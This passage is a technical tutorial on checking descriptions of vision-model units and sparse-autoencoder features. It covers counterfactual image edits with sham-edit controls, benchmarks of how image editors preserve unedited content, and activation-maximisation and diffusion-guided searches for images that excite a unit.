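| Few | High | The description may fit, but it needs more correct images |
| Few | Near 0.5 | The description may be wrong, but there are too few correct images to be sure |
| None | Cannot be calculated | The generated images provide no test of the description |

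## Adding or removing a concept by editing an image

Generated pictures of bow ties usually contain collars and faces too, and any of these might activate the unit. Editing a single photograph avoids much of this problem. A researcher starts with a photograph of a man in a bow tie, makes a second version without the tie, and records the unit's activation on both. If nothing else differs, the collar and the face can't explain a change in activation.

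An edited photograph should also be closer to what the unit normally processes than a fully generated picture, since most of it still comes from a camera. But editing often changes more than the intended concept, and the unit may respond to those other changes.

### Comparing a photograph with its own edit

Let $x_i$ be a photograph that shows the concept and $x_i^-$ the version without it. The effect of the concept in that photograph is the difference in activation, and the overall effect is the average over $n$ photographs:

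$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i) - a(x_i^-)\right]$$

Activations vary greatly between photographs for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as lighting and scale. Most of these influences affect both versions of a photograph equally, so they cancel out in the difference between their activations. If activations have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ between the two versions, the differences have standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$.

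Suppose $\sigma$ is 1.5 and $\rho$ is 0.9. The differences then have a standard deviation of about 0.67, so estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.1 takes 45 photographs and their edits. Comparing unrelated photographs with and without bow ties would take about 450 of each for the same precision.

### What each kind of editing leaves unchanged

An instruction-based editor redraws the whole picture, so parts the instruction doesn't mention can change too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, give typical examples: "add glasses" also alters the person's hair and skin, "change the car's color" redraws the background, and "remove the sign" shifts the lighting of the entire scene. They trained an editor with rewards for carrying out the instruction and leaving everything else alone, which reduced the change outside the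 target area by only 8.4%.

Some of the unwanted change comes from compression. Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Déjà-VAE* that compressing and decoding a picture does not restore it exactly, so the picture loses detail and shifts in colour even without an edit. The editing model then adds further changes.

Masked inpainting can protect the rest of the photograph by copying it back. If $y$ is the editor's output and $A$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the edited area and 0 outside, the final picture is

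$$x' = (1-A)\odot x + A\odot y$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, use this formula to add and remove medical findings, with a mask that fades out over eight pixels so that the edge doesn't leave a visible line. In regions that were supposed to stay the same, copying back the original pixels cut the average error from 0.0190 to 0.0075 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Some error remained because the formula protects only what lies outside the mask, and the mask can cover the wrong area.

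If the researcher resizes or compresses the edited image differently from the original, every pixel may also change slightly, even those outside the edit. Both images should go through the same steps.

A mask can also be too small. If it covers a leash but not the leash's shadow, the edited photograph shows a shadow with nothing to cast it. An instruction-based editor may remove the shadow too, which makes the picture look more natural but changes more than the leash itself.

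Pasting inserts an object cut from another photograph. It gives the researcher exact control over the object and its position, and every pixel outside the object stays the same. However, the pasted object often has the wrong lighting and sharp edges, and a unit may respond to those. Harmonisation, in which an editor blends the object into the scene, makes it look more natural but changes the image further. Libman and colleagues include pasting followed by harmonisation in their tests because unwanted changes build up over the two steps.

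| Method | What stays the same | What may change besides the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based editing | Nothing for certain | Lighting, textures, faces and background |
| Masked inpainting with the original pixels copied back | Everything outside the mask | Other content inside the mask, and the mask's edge |
| Pasting | Everything the object doesn't cover | Lighting and edges of the object |
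| Pasting and harmonising | Nothing for certain, unless the original pixels are copied back | The object's surroundings and sometimes its appearance |

### What takes the concept's place

When an image editor removes an object, it has to fill the gap. It may replace a dog on a lawn with grass, a bush or a toy, for example. The measured effect is the unit's activation with the dog minus its activation with the replacement. Replacing the dog with a bush therefore makes the dog seem less important than it is if the unit also responds weakly to bushes, and more important if bushes suppress the unit.

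One remedy is to fill the gap in several ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on a photograph of a dog, and 0.9, 1.1 and 2.2 when the dog is replaced by grass, paving and a bush. The estimated effect of the dog is about 2 with grass or paving, but only 0.8 with the bush. The researcher should find out why the bush gives a different result before averaging the three estimates. The neuron's description may be missing something, or the inpainting model may have drawn a bush that looks like a dog.

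Replacing a concept is a more specific test than removing it. Swapping the dog for a cat of the same size keeps an animal in the picture, so a drop in activation shows that the unit distinguishes dogs from cats. It doesn't show that the unit requires a dog to activate, because the cat may have suppressed the activation.

Adding a concept tests whether it is sufficient to activate a unit, while removing it tests whether it is necessary, so the two tests can give different results. If a unit activates only when a dog and a leash appear together, removing the leash stops the activation, but adding a leash to an empty lawn has little effect.

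Insertion and removal also fail in different ways. Inserting a leash tests only the particular leash that the editor draws. When a leash is removed, the original comes from a real photograph, and the synthetic part is the filling that replaces it.

### Sham edits

Editing a photograph can itself change the neuron's activation, so comparing the original with the edited version does not isolate the effect of the concept. A sham edit helps separate the two effects by putting the photograph through the same tool without changing the tested concept. The difference in activation between the original and the sham edit measures the effect of editing. The concept's effect is estimated by comparing the sham edit with the counterfactual edit, which adds or removes the concept.

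The simplest sham edit is to tell the editor "Keep the image unchanged." Libman and colleagues gave several editors this instruction ten times in a row on each picture to measure how far the output drifts from the original. They describe the unwanted changes as weak but widespread, whereas intended local edits are strong and concentrated. Their method therefore reverses small changes and keeps large ones. With an exactly reversible version of the compression step, it kept pictures nearly intact after fifty such instructions, while the standard editors degraded them badly. It works less well when an edit affects the whole picture or moves objects, and can then leave ghost images.

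Telling the editor to change nothing reveals the unintended changes it usually makes, but doesn't require it to erase an object and invent a background. Removing something else of about the same size, such as a stick on the grass, is a closer match to removing a leash. The stick must be irrelevant to the unit, and the researcher may not know whether it is. For masked inpainting, the equivalent is to repaint a patch of grass with the same shape and area as the leash. Using two kinds of sham edit gives some protection if one is a bad choice.

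A sham edit also helps show whether results from edited images apply to photographs. If the sham and the original give almost the same activation, this editor's disturbance of this photograph has little effect on the unit. If they differ by as much as the supposed effect of the concept, the edit provides little evidence about how the unit responds to photographs, even after subtracting the sham's effect.

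### A dog on a leash

Suppose a unit's description is "leash", and a photograph of a dog on a leash gives an activation of 4.0. The researcher makes four edited versions, and the unit gives these activations:

| Version | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 4.0 |
| Sham edit, with dog and leash both kept | 3.6 |
| Leash removed | 1.5 |
| Dog removed | 1.2 |
| Dog and leash both removed | 1.0 |

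The naive effect of the leash is $4.0 - 1.5 = 2.5$. But the sham edit lowered the activation by 0.4 without touching the leash, so the corrected effect is $3.6 - 1.5 = 2.1$, and about a sixth of the naive effect came from the editing itself.

The 2.1 is still the leash's effect only when the image contains a dog. Without the dog, the effect is $1.2 - 1.0 = 0.2$. Arranging the four edited versions by what they contain makes this easier to see.

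| | With leash | Without leash | Effect of the leash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dog | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Without dog | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Effect of the dog | 2.4 | 0.5 | |

If the dog and the leash contributed separately, the activation with both would be about $1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7$. The actual activation is 3.6, and the extra 1.9 is the interaction. It equals the difference between the leash's effect with the dog and its effect without the dog, $2.1 - 0.2$. The unit responds strongly only when both are present, so "dog on a leash" is a better description than "leash" or "dog".

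A researcher who made only the second edit would have concluded that the unit detects leashes. One who removed only the dog would have found a corrected effect of 2.4 and concluded that the unit detects dogs. Both removals pass as tests of necessity, but the version with neither object is needed to show how little each contributes alone.

The smallest effects in the table are the least certain. If the researcher removed the dog first and then ran the editor again to remove the leash, the last version went through the editor twice and the others only once. One pass of the sham edit caused a drop of 0.4, so a second pass could explain the entire 0.2 effect. *ACEdit* (2026) measured how unrequested changes build up over ten edits in a row. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means no unrequested changes, its base model averaged 3.03, and a version trained to resist drift averaged 3.85. The researcher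 can avoid the problem by removing both objects in a single edit, or by using sham edits to give every version the same number of passes.

These results also come from one photograph. The dog may have been looking up at the person holding the leash, and the editor may have changed the dog's expression when removing the leash. If the interaction appears in thirty photographs with different dogs, leashes and backgrounds, that explanation becomes much less likely.

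### How often editors alter what they should keep

An edit can fail by leaving out the requested change or by changing something else. Chen and colleagues call these unimplemented and unintended changes. For example, a researcher might try to remove the leash from a photo of a dog. If the leash is still there after the edit, its measured effect will be too small, and the researcher may reject a correct description. If the edit removes the leash but also blurs the dog, the leash may seem more important than it is.

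*GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured both failures on 1,080 edits of photographs and illustrations. GPT-4o answered a multiple-choice question about each edited picture to check whether the change had happened. A program then masked out the object and compared the rest of the picture with the original to measure what else had changed. The table includes one of the paper's measures, structural similarity, which equals 1 when two pictures are identical.

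| Editor | Correct additions | Correct removals | Similarity outside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 94.7% | 83.2% | 0.57 |
| OmniGen | 78.3% | 46.7% | 0.46 |
| MagicBrush | 70.8% | 48.3% | 0.87 |
| OneDiffusion | 49.2% | 14.2% | 0.96 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 38.3% | 39.2% | 0.75 |

OneDiffusion preserved the most of the original image, partly because it often left the image unchanged. Its 14.2% score on removal is hardly evidence that it can remove objects, since GPT-4o answered 17% of all the questions correctly from the unedited pictures. GPT-Image-1 made the requested change most reliably but was among the worst at preserving the rest of the image. Most of these editors were better at adding objects than at removing them, so a removal test may require rejecting more edits than an insertion test.

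Whether changes outside the edited object matter depends on the unit. In that area, images edited by GPT-Image-1 and MagicBrush had the same CLIP similarity to the originals, 0.95, but very different structural similarities. GPT-Image-1 had apparently redrawn the same scene with different details. A unit that responds to kitchens might respond the same way to the redrawn scene, but an early-layer unit that responds to fine texture probably would not.

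Small objects are harder to edit. *DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten editors on 1,889 edits, most of them to objects that take up less than 1% of the picture. On a 100-point scale for preserving the rest of the picture, GPT-Image-1 scored 35.17 and Bagel-Think 86.43. When GPT-Image-1 could not find the object, it tended to change something else, whereas Bagel-Think tended to leave the picture alone. Neither made the requested edits well, and even the best editor, Gemini-3-Pro, averaged only 48.97 for following the instruction. It often found the right object but changed too much about it.

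Hong and colleagues made correct examples for their benchmark by cropping the picture around the object, editing the crop and putting it back. They used proportionally wider margins for smaller objects, because a tight crop gives the editor too little context and produces visible seams. People drew the bounding boxes because detectors often missed such small objects. The same method would suit adding or removing a bow tie on a distant figure, and it confines any unwanted changes to the crop.

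Newer editors do better, but they still sometimes change more than requested. In *Image-Space Rule Discovery*, Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka (2026) tested five editors on printed worksheets, with tasks such as marking where two lines cross. The table gives the share of 2,200 outputs that met the target, and the share that also kept the printed lines and text intact.

| Editor | Met the target | Also kept the rest intact |
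|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 53.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B (hosted version) | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 14.6% | under 0.1% |

Nano Banana Pro damaged something else in about 8% of its otherwise successful outputs, compared with 29% for Qwen-Image-Edit. InstructPix2Pix, the editor in the original version of MAIA, kept the rest of the image intact in only one of 322 otherwise successful outputs. Worksheets are a severe test, because a slightly redrawn line counts as damage, while a similar change in a photograph of grass would be invisible. The percentages therefore don't carry over to photographs, but the ranking is probably informative. *MIEScore* (2026), which collected human ratings of twelve editors, likewise found that Nano-Banana-Pro, GPT-Image-2 and Wan2.7-Image were the most consistent at preserving what should stay unchanged.

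Choosing the best of several attempts also helps. *RePair* (2026) made matched pairs by editing either a picture or its caption, and kept the best of three candidates. Of 800 checked results, 60 were not clearly valid. In 34 of these, the edit did not fully make the requested change, and in 21 the image editor had rebuilt the scene instead of changing the target. Only one of the 60 had a visible flaw such as a distorted object, so looking for obvious flaws would have missed almost all of them.

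### Checking where the picture changed

A program can reject many bad edits before the researcher measures any activations. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, developed such a check for a study of vision-language models. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the editing instruction and identifies the target object and the type of edit.
2. A detector and a segmentation model outline the object. They use the original picture for a removal or modification and the edited picture for an addition, since an added object exists only there. The program widens the outline slightly to make a mask $M$.
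3. The program aligns the edited picture with the original, because editors sometimes shift or stretch the whole scene by a few pixels.
4. It marks each pixel as changed if its colour, edges or local structure differ by more than a set amount.
5. It calculates the share of changed pixels inside the mask, $r_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $r_{\text{out}}$. The edit passes if $r_{\text{in}} > 10\%$ and $r_{\text{out}} < 30\%$.

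Edits that failed got one more attempt, and about a fifth of them then succeeded. The check agreed with one human judge on 89.8% of 128 edits and with another on 95.3%. The two judges agreed with each other on 86.7%.

The limits are loose for testing a unit. If a leash covers 2% of a photograph, an edit can pass even if it changes only a tenth of the leash and nearly 30% of everything else. That might be acceptable for asking a language model whether the dog has a leash, but a unit could respond to the changes in the background. A stricter limit outside the mask would reject more edits, but any change in the unit's response would be more likely to come from the leash. That limit could be set by running sham edits to measure how much the background can change without affecting the unit's response.

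The check also can't confirm what the edited picture shows, because it only measures where the picture changed. Replacing a leash with a rope, for example, changes many pixels in the right place. A vision-language model should therefore also determine whether the edited picture contains a leash, as with generated images. Aligning the original and edited pictures helps locate the changes, but warping only one of them would add another difference between them. The unit should therefore process the edited picture as the editor produced it, or both pictures after the same treatment.

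### Choosing the starting photographs

If a unit's activation can't go below zero and is already zero on a photograph of a dog, removing the dog can't lower it, so the edit doesn't test whether the unit needs a dog to activate. Suppose a researcher removes the dog from 100 photographs. The unit was active on 40 of them, and its activation falls by 2.0 on each of those and stays at zero on the rest. The average drop over all 100 is only 0.8. It is clearer to report that the unit was active on 40% of the photographs and that removing the dog lowered its activation by 2.0 on those.

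If a test edits only the unit's top-activating images, the activation tends to fall whatever the editor removes. These photographs rank highest partly because many small details happen to raise the unit's activation, and almost any edit disturbs some of them. Researchers can measure the size of this fall by making sham edits to the same photographs. Using ordinary photographs instead would underestimate it. Including images with moderate activations also shows whether the concept matters over more of the unit's range.

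A photograph chosen for an insertion must not already show the concept. Afaq and Raza don't treat a finding as absent from an X-ray just because the report doesn't mention it. Similarly, a photograph whose caption doesn't mention a dog may still have one in the background, so a person or a model has to check the image itself. The setting also matters, because adding a leash to a photograph of a dog tests a different combination from adding one to a photograph of a kitchen table. An "and" unit for dog and leash will respond only to the first.

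Researchers who use a firing threshold can estimate necessity under removal from the photographs that still make the unit fire after the sham edit. Suppose 100 photographs make the unit fire, 90 still do after the sham edit, and removing the concept stops the unit from firing on 63 of those 90. The estimate is 63/90, or 70%. The ten photographs on which the sham edit alone stopped the unit from firing are left out, because removing the concept could not show any further effect.

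The analysis also has to account for multiple edits of the same photograph. Five edits of each of 20 photographs give 100 differences, but these are not independent, since an unusual photograph affects all five of its edits. If the differences from one photograph have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 provide only about as much information as 33 independent ones. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) compares editors using standard errors clustered by source image. Afaq and Raza cluster by patient, a level above the image, because their 2,400 requests come from 1,200 people. For a unit, the simplest solution is to average the differences for each photograph and use those averages as the sample.

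Averaging can also obscure differences between photographs. A mean drop of 1.0 might come from a drop of 1.0 in every photograph, or a drop of 2.0 in half and none in the rest. The second pattern would suggest that something else in the unaffected photographs is enough to activate the unit, as with a unit that fires on either snow or dogs.

### What makes a good counterfactual

The smallest realistic change that flips a classifier's decision isn't always the most informative one. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that search for it. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a faint change to many unrelated pixels may flip the decision, but a person learns much more from a clear change to the mouth. They also argue that a poor-quality picture that reveals what the model uses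 is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't.

They propose three criteria, adapted from work on expert systems in the 1990s:

- Fidelity means that the change could plausibly occur and that the model responds strongly to it, beyond some local quirk of its calculations.
- Understandability means that only a few features change, and that people can recognise them.
- Sufficiency means that there are enough different counterfactuals to show the various things the model relies on. This is a different meaning from the sufficiency of a concept for a unit.

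The criteria were written for classifiers, but with small changes they also apply to units. By the fidelity criterion, removing the whole leash is better than finding an invisible pattern that lowers the activation. By the understandability criterion, it is better to remove the leash without also removing the dog's collar. The sufficiency criterion is a reason to test the dog as well, since testing only the leash would have given the wrong description in the worked example.

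A description can also be tested by changing the feature and drawing the result. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a public sparse autoencoder that has 6,144 features. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, the program moves the list in the direction of one feature, and a diffusion model draws a picture from the new list. A person can then see what the feature stands for by comparing the pictures before and after the change.

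Some of the automatic names were misleading. CLIP-Dissect had named one feature "tracks", but the pairs showed that it represented a central view down a receding railway track rather than rails in general. Features named "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of a railway carriage. These pairs are a good source of better descriptions, but the diffusion model determines how each change is drawn and may add things that usually accompany the feature. A researcher could check the new description of "tracks" with ordinary photo editing, by removing the rails from a central view and adding rails at the side of a scene.

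### Editing the road ahead of a self-driving model

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) make the most extensive recent use of image edits to study sparse-autoencoder features. They trained a model that plans a car's path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and its intended route. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 features on the internal list of numbers the model uses to plan the path.

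These features combine all three inputs, so a feature that seems to detect red lights might really detect that the car is slowing down. Across systematic combinations of the inputs, the picture alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and another 18.5% depended on the picture together with the route or the motion. Edits can isolate the visual part because the other inputs stay the same. The procedure had four steps:

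1. An object detector listed what was in the camera image.
2. A vision-language model used the list and the image to propose at most one edit that suited the scene, such as adding a pedestrian where there was a crossing. It had to choose from a fixed set of changes to traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians.
3. A diffusion-based editor carried out the instruction.
4. The driving model processed the original and the edited image with the same motion history and route, and the program recorded the change in every feature and in the planned path.

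This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. They included 193 lights changed from green to red, 145 added pedestrians, 95 lights changed from red to green and 46 added stop signs. Only 46 edits removed an object, so the study mainly covers the effects of adding objects and changing colours.

In one example, turning green lights red strongly changed a small set of features and switched the planned path from driving on to stopping. Adding a stop sign in another scene changed a different set and shortened the path. Gagvani and colleagues then tested whether the features that responded to an edit also affected the driving. They raised each feature directly, without editing the image, and measured the change in braking. For edits that should make a car stop, 61% of these interventions changed the braking in the direction that the feature's response to the edit predicted, compared with the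 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explained only about 3% of the variation in braking.

The edits therefore show that some features respond to visual changes, but they are weak evidence of how each feature affects the driving. A single feature may have little influence on a path that depends on many of them. The features with the largest changes among the 384 will include some that changed by chance, and measuring them again on a separate set of edits would show how many respond consistently.

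Gagvani and colleagues compared each edited image directly with the original, so their results include any effect of editing itself. In one example they show, the editor added an oddly placed stop sign, but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. If a feature changed there, the missing cars could be the reason. The permitted edits included no irrelevant change, such as repainting a parked car, that could have served as a control for the effects of editing.

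Editing traffic lights in both directions provides a partial substitute. If the editor's disturbance always made the model more cautious, both edits should shorten the planned path. In the published examples, changing green to red shortened the path and changing red to green extended it, which suggests that the model was responding to the colour of the light. However, each edit removes one colour and adds the other, so a feature that rises after a green-to-red edit may be responding to the red light or to the loss of the green one. A version with the light switched off would help to distinguish these explanations.

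## Searching for images that drive a unit

The tests so far start from a description or a concept chosen by a researcher, so they can miss responses that nobody thought of. For example, a unit labelled "television screen" may also respond to the people on the screen, but pictures generated from the label may not include any people. Researchers can instead search for images that excite the unit and then check whether the description covers them. If an image strongly excites the unit but doesn't fit the description, the description is probably incomplete, which otherwise shows up mainly in tests of coverage.

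### Activation maximisation

The basic method, activation maximisation, dates from a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues. It treats the pixels of an image as adjustable numbers. A program starts with a random image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, and moves all the pixels in the direction that raises it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives this step, in the notation used here, as

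$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats it for a fixed number of steps or until some other stopping rule applies. It finds only a local maximum, so different starting images can lead to different results.

An unrestricted search covers so many possible images that it usually ends at a pattern that excites the unit but looks like nothing in particular. Researchers therefore added rules that favour smooth or slightly blurred images. These rules helped, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (*VITAL*, 2025) still describe many of the results as unrecognisable, with repetitive patterns and artefacts.

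Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, instead restricted the search to images that a neural network can generate. Their generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $y$, called a code, into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. The search changes the code, not the pixels:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \left[a(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert\right]$$

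The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.005$, and a limit on each entry keep the code close to those of real photographs. The resulting pictures looked much more realistic, and some showed things that a label had missed. People had labelled one unit in a scene classifier as a detector of television screens, but the search also produced images of people on television.

A generator trained on ordinary photographs might make every unit's pictures look like ordinary photographs, whatever the unit had learned. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. The first classifier's altered images had their quarters shuffled, the second's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. For units trained on altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out details. The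 pictures therefore reflected what the units had learned, at least for these properties. The generator still produced poor faces, and its pictures were less clear when the network under test had a different architecture from the one used to train the generator.

### Predicting activations from optimised images

An image can excite a unit strongly without helping people predict how the unit responds to photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much such images help, using a popular 2017 method that optimises an image without a learned generator.

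Each trial tested one channel of Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier. The participant saw nine images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These reference images were either all optimised or all photographs. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and the participant had to choose the one with the high activation. Ten people did this for 45 channels.

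Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, accuracy was 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. It fell to about 65% and 73% when participants saw only one strongly activating image. Experts did no better than lay people.

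Optimised images are therefore informative, but less so than photographs, which are easier to collect. The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the reference photographs came from the same extremes of the same dataset as the two test photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should show how a unit behaves on natural images. Their result covers one older method, so it does not show how informative the more realistic images from diffusion models would be.

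The optimised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs, so they may show how a unit responds to inputs it never normally receives. Stopping the search early, when the activation matched that of the photographs, produced images that had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. Recognisable patterns appeared only at activations far above the natural range.

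### Learning a prompt that excites a unit

Diffusion models provide a much stronger restriction to realistic images than the 2016 generator did. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, use one to search for words. Their method learns a prompt whose pictures excite one or more chosen units, which can be hidden units or a classifier's output units. It needs no photographs. Each step of the search works as follows:

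1. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, receives a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". It also receives a list of 768 adjustable numbers, which are the only part of the system that the search changes.
2. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a score for each blank, and the program samples one word per blank. It uses a form of sampling that still allows it to calculate gradients.
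3. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence.
4. The vision model processes the picture, and the program calculates a loss. It then works backwards through the vision model, the generator and BERT to find how to change the adjustable numbers.

If $a_k$ is the activation of the $k$-th chosen unit, the loss is

$$L = \sum_k \ell(a_k) - \sum_i \log s_i(y_i)$$

For a hidden unit, $\ell(a) = -a$, so a higher activation lowers the loss. For a class output, $\ell(a) = -\log a$, where $a$ is the probability of the class. In the second sum, $y_i$ is the best word found so far for blank $i$, and $s_i(y_i)$ is the probability BERT gives it.

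Carnemolla and colleagues added the second sum because the signal from the vision model was too weak after passing back through the generator. The extra term pushes BERT directly towards words that have already given a low loss. A candidate becomes the best word only if its loss is low on average over all its appearances, so a single image with a low loss is not enough. In one search for the class "patio", the best word changed from "head" and "book" through "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio".

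The main test used 30 output units of an ImageNet classifier, one for each of 30 classes. Earlier work had found that the classifier's five most important features were incidental ones, such as the background, for half of these classes and belonged to the object itself for the other half. After each search, Stable Diffusion made 100 new pictures from the final prompt. The table shows the percentage of these pictures that the classifier assigned to the intended class. DiffExplainer is an earlier method that learns a prompt made of numbers instead of words.

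| Prompt | Incidental features | Object features | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| DEXTER without the second sum | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

Nearly all of DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes from the classes with incidental features. A search should help most with these classes, because their names don't mention the surroundings that the classifier relies on. However, the results vary greatly between classes, with standard deviations of 15 to 31 points for DEXTER.

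The evidence for hidden units is less direct. Carnemolla and colleagues searched for pictures that excite units in the layer before the output. 100 people then compared these pictures with the highlighted regions of photographs that excite the same units. They found more similarities of meaning and context in DEXTER's pictures, and more of shape, texture and colour in DiffExplainer's. An object is easier to describe in a few words than an exact texture, so DEXTER is probably a poor choice for units in early layers.

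DEXTER collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the target class. GPT-4o mini writes a one-sentence caption for each, and a second instance receives only the captions and writes a report on what they share and whether the class seems biased. In one experiment, the classifier was trained to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using images in which most of the older people were women. The report on the older group mentioned that most were women, but it also noted mainly "youthful characteristics". That may reflect the faces Stable Diffusion tends to generate rather than anything the classifier learned. People rated the reports at about 4 out of 5 for how well they identified the presence or absence of gender bias, but this rating doesn't cover the reports' other claims.

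### Guiding the diffusion process directly

Some preferences are too specific for a short prompt. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, therefore adjust the inputs of the diffusion process itself. They use a version of Stable Diffusion in which the starting noise and the encoded prompts completely determine the picture. The search changes the starting noise $z_T$, the encoded prompt $c_t$ at each step, and the encoded empty prompt $\varnothing_t$ used for guidance:

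$$\max_{z_T,\,(c_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} a\big(D(z_0)\big)$$

Here $z_0$ is the fully denoised grid and $D$ is the decoder. The program calculates the gradient by backpropagating through the decoder and every denoising step. It averages the activation over several noisy crops of the image, which makes it harder for an invisible pixel pattern to raise the score.

The search needs a good starting prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the unit's five most activating training images, and Stable Diffusion generates eight pictures of each object. The object whose pictures activate the unit most on average provides the first prompt.

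Four units in one ImageNet classifier all respond to some kind of water, but the optimised pictures show a different kind for each, and the pictures for one unit do not strongly activate the others. For two of them, "water" was the best of the listed objects, yet pictures from the plain prompt produced only weak activations. A test like CoSy could have rejected "water" for these units without showing that the description was just too broad. The optimised pictures activated them more strongly than any training image did.

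DiG-IN can also start from a photograph and push the unit's activation up or down. It first finds starting noise and empty-prompt values that reproduce the photograph, then changes them to raise or lower the activation. If $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ the new picture and $S$ a mask covering the main object, the search for a higher activation maximises, in simplified form,

$$a(x') - w\,\lVert S \odot (x' - x)\rVert^2$$

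The penalty discourages changes to the object but allows them in the background. Augustin and colleagues applied this to a unit that matters for the class "fiddler crab" but, according to earlier work, responds to something other than the crab. Raising the unit's activation added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. For a unit linked to "prairie chicken", the same procedure added and removed dry grass. The animals stayed almost the same, but the classifier's confidence in each class changed greatly with the activation.

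Unlike an ordinary counterfactual edit, in which the researcher chooses what to add or remove, this search can reveal a concept that nobody had proposed. But the result depends on the mask, since a search that can change only the background will tend to find something in the background. The search may also combine the sand with smaller changes that raise the activation. Adding sand to new photographs in a separate edit, with sham edits for comparison, would measure its effect more fairly.

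### How the generator's prior affects the search

A generator has a prior, which means that it produces some kinds of image often, others rarely and many not at all. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how a search should balance this prior against the unit's activation. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image under the prior. Among all the ways of drawing images that reach a chosen average activation, the one closest to the prior is

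$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the activation has no influence, and larger values of $\beta$ favour images that activate the unit more strongly. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose 10% of a generator's images show television programmes and 0.1% show test cards. A unit's activation is 3 for programmes and 6 for test cards. At $\beta = 1$, programmes have a weight of $0.1e^3 \approx 2.0$ and test cards $0.001e^6 \approx 0.4$, so programmes appear about five times as often even though test cards activate the unit twice as strongly. At $\beta = 2$, test cards appear about four times as often as programmes. But if the generator never produces test cards, $p(x)$ is zero for them and they won't appear at any value of $\beta$.

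The prior therefore keeps the images plausible but hides preferences for things the generator can't draw, while other kinds of search miss different preferences. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss concepts that Stable Diffusion hasn't learned, and some of their pictures have the badly formed hands and feet typical of that model.

| Search | What it changes | What it is likely to miss |
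|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | Every pixel | Little in principle, but people often can't recognise the result |
| Generator code | The input to a 2016 generator | Faces and other things the generator draws badly |
| DEXTER | The words of a prompt | Shapes and textures that a few words can't specify |
| DiG-IN | Starting noise and encoded prompts | Concepts Stable Diffusion can't draw, and second concepts of the same unit |

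Zhou and colleagues also criticise methods that search using text prompts, because the prompt loses information about the unit. Their own method uses the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature to steer the diffusion process directly, and they apply it to DINOv3, a recent vision model. The search is then no longer limited to what a prompt can describe, but it is still limited to images the diffusion model can generate.

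The prior also adds things that the unit may not respond to. Nguyen and colleagues argued that if an image made to excite a "lawn mower" unit contains grass, the unit has probably learned to use the grass. That inference is weaker with a modern generator, which usually draws grass around a lawn mower. Comparing the optimised picture with ordinary pictures from the starting prompt helps, because if those also contain grass, the grass in the optimised picture is poor evidence that the unit prefers it.

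### From a search result to a fresh test

A unit's high activation on an optimised image can't confirm a new description, because the search selected the image for that activation. A network can also contain circuits that make optimised images misleading. Optimised images can suggest hypotheses, but testing them requires images that played no part in the search.

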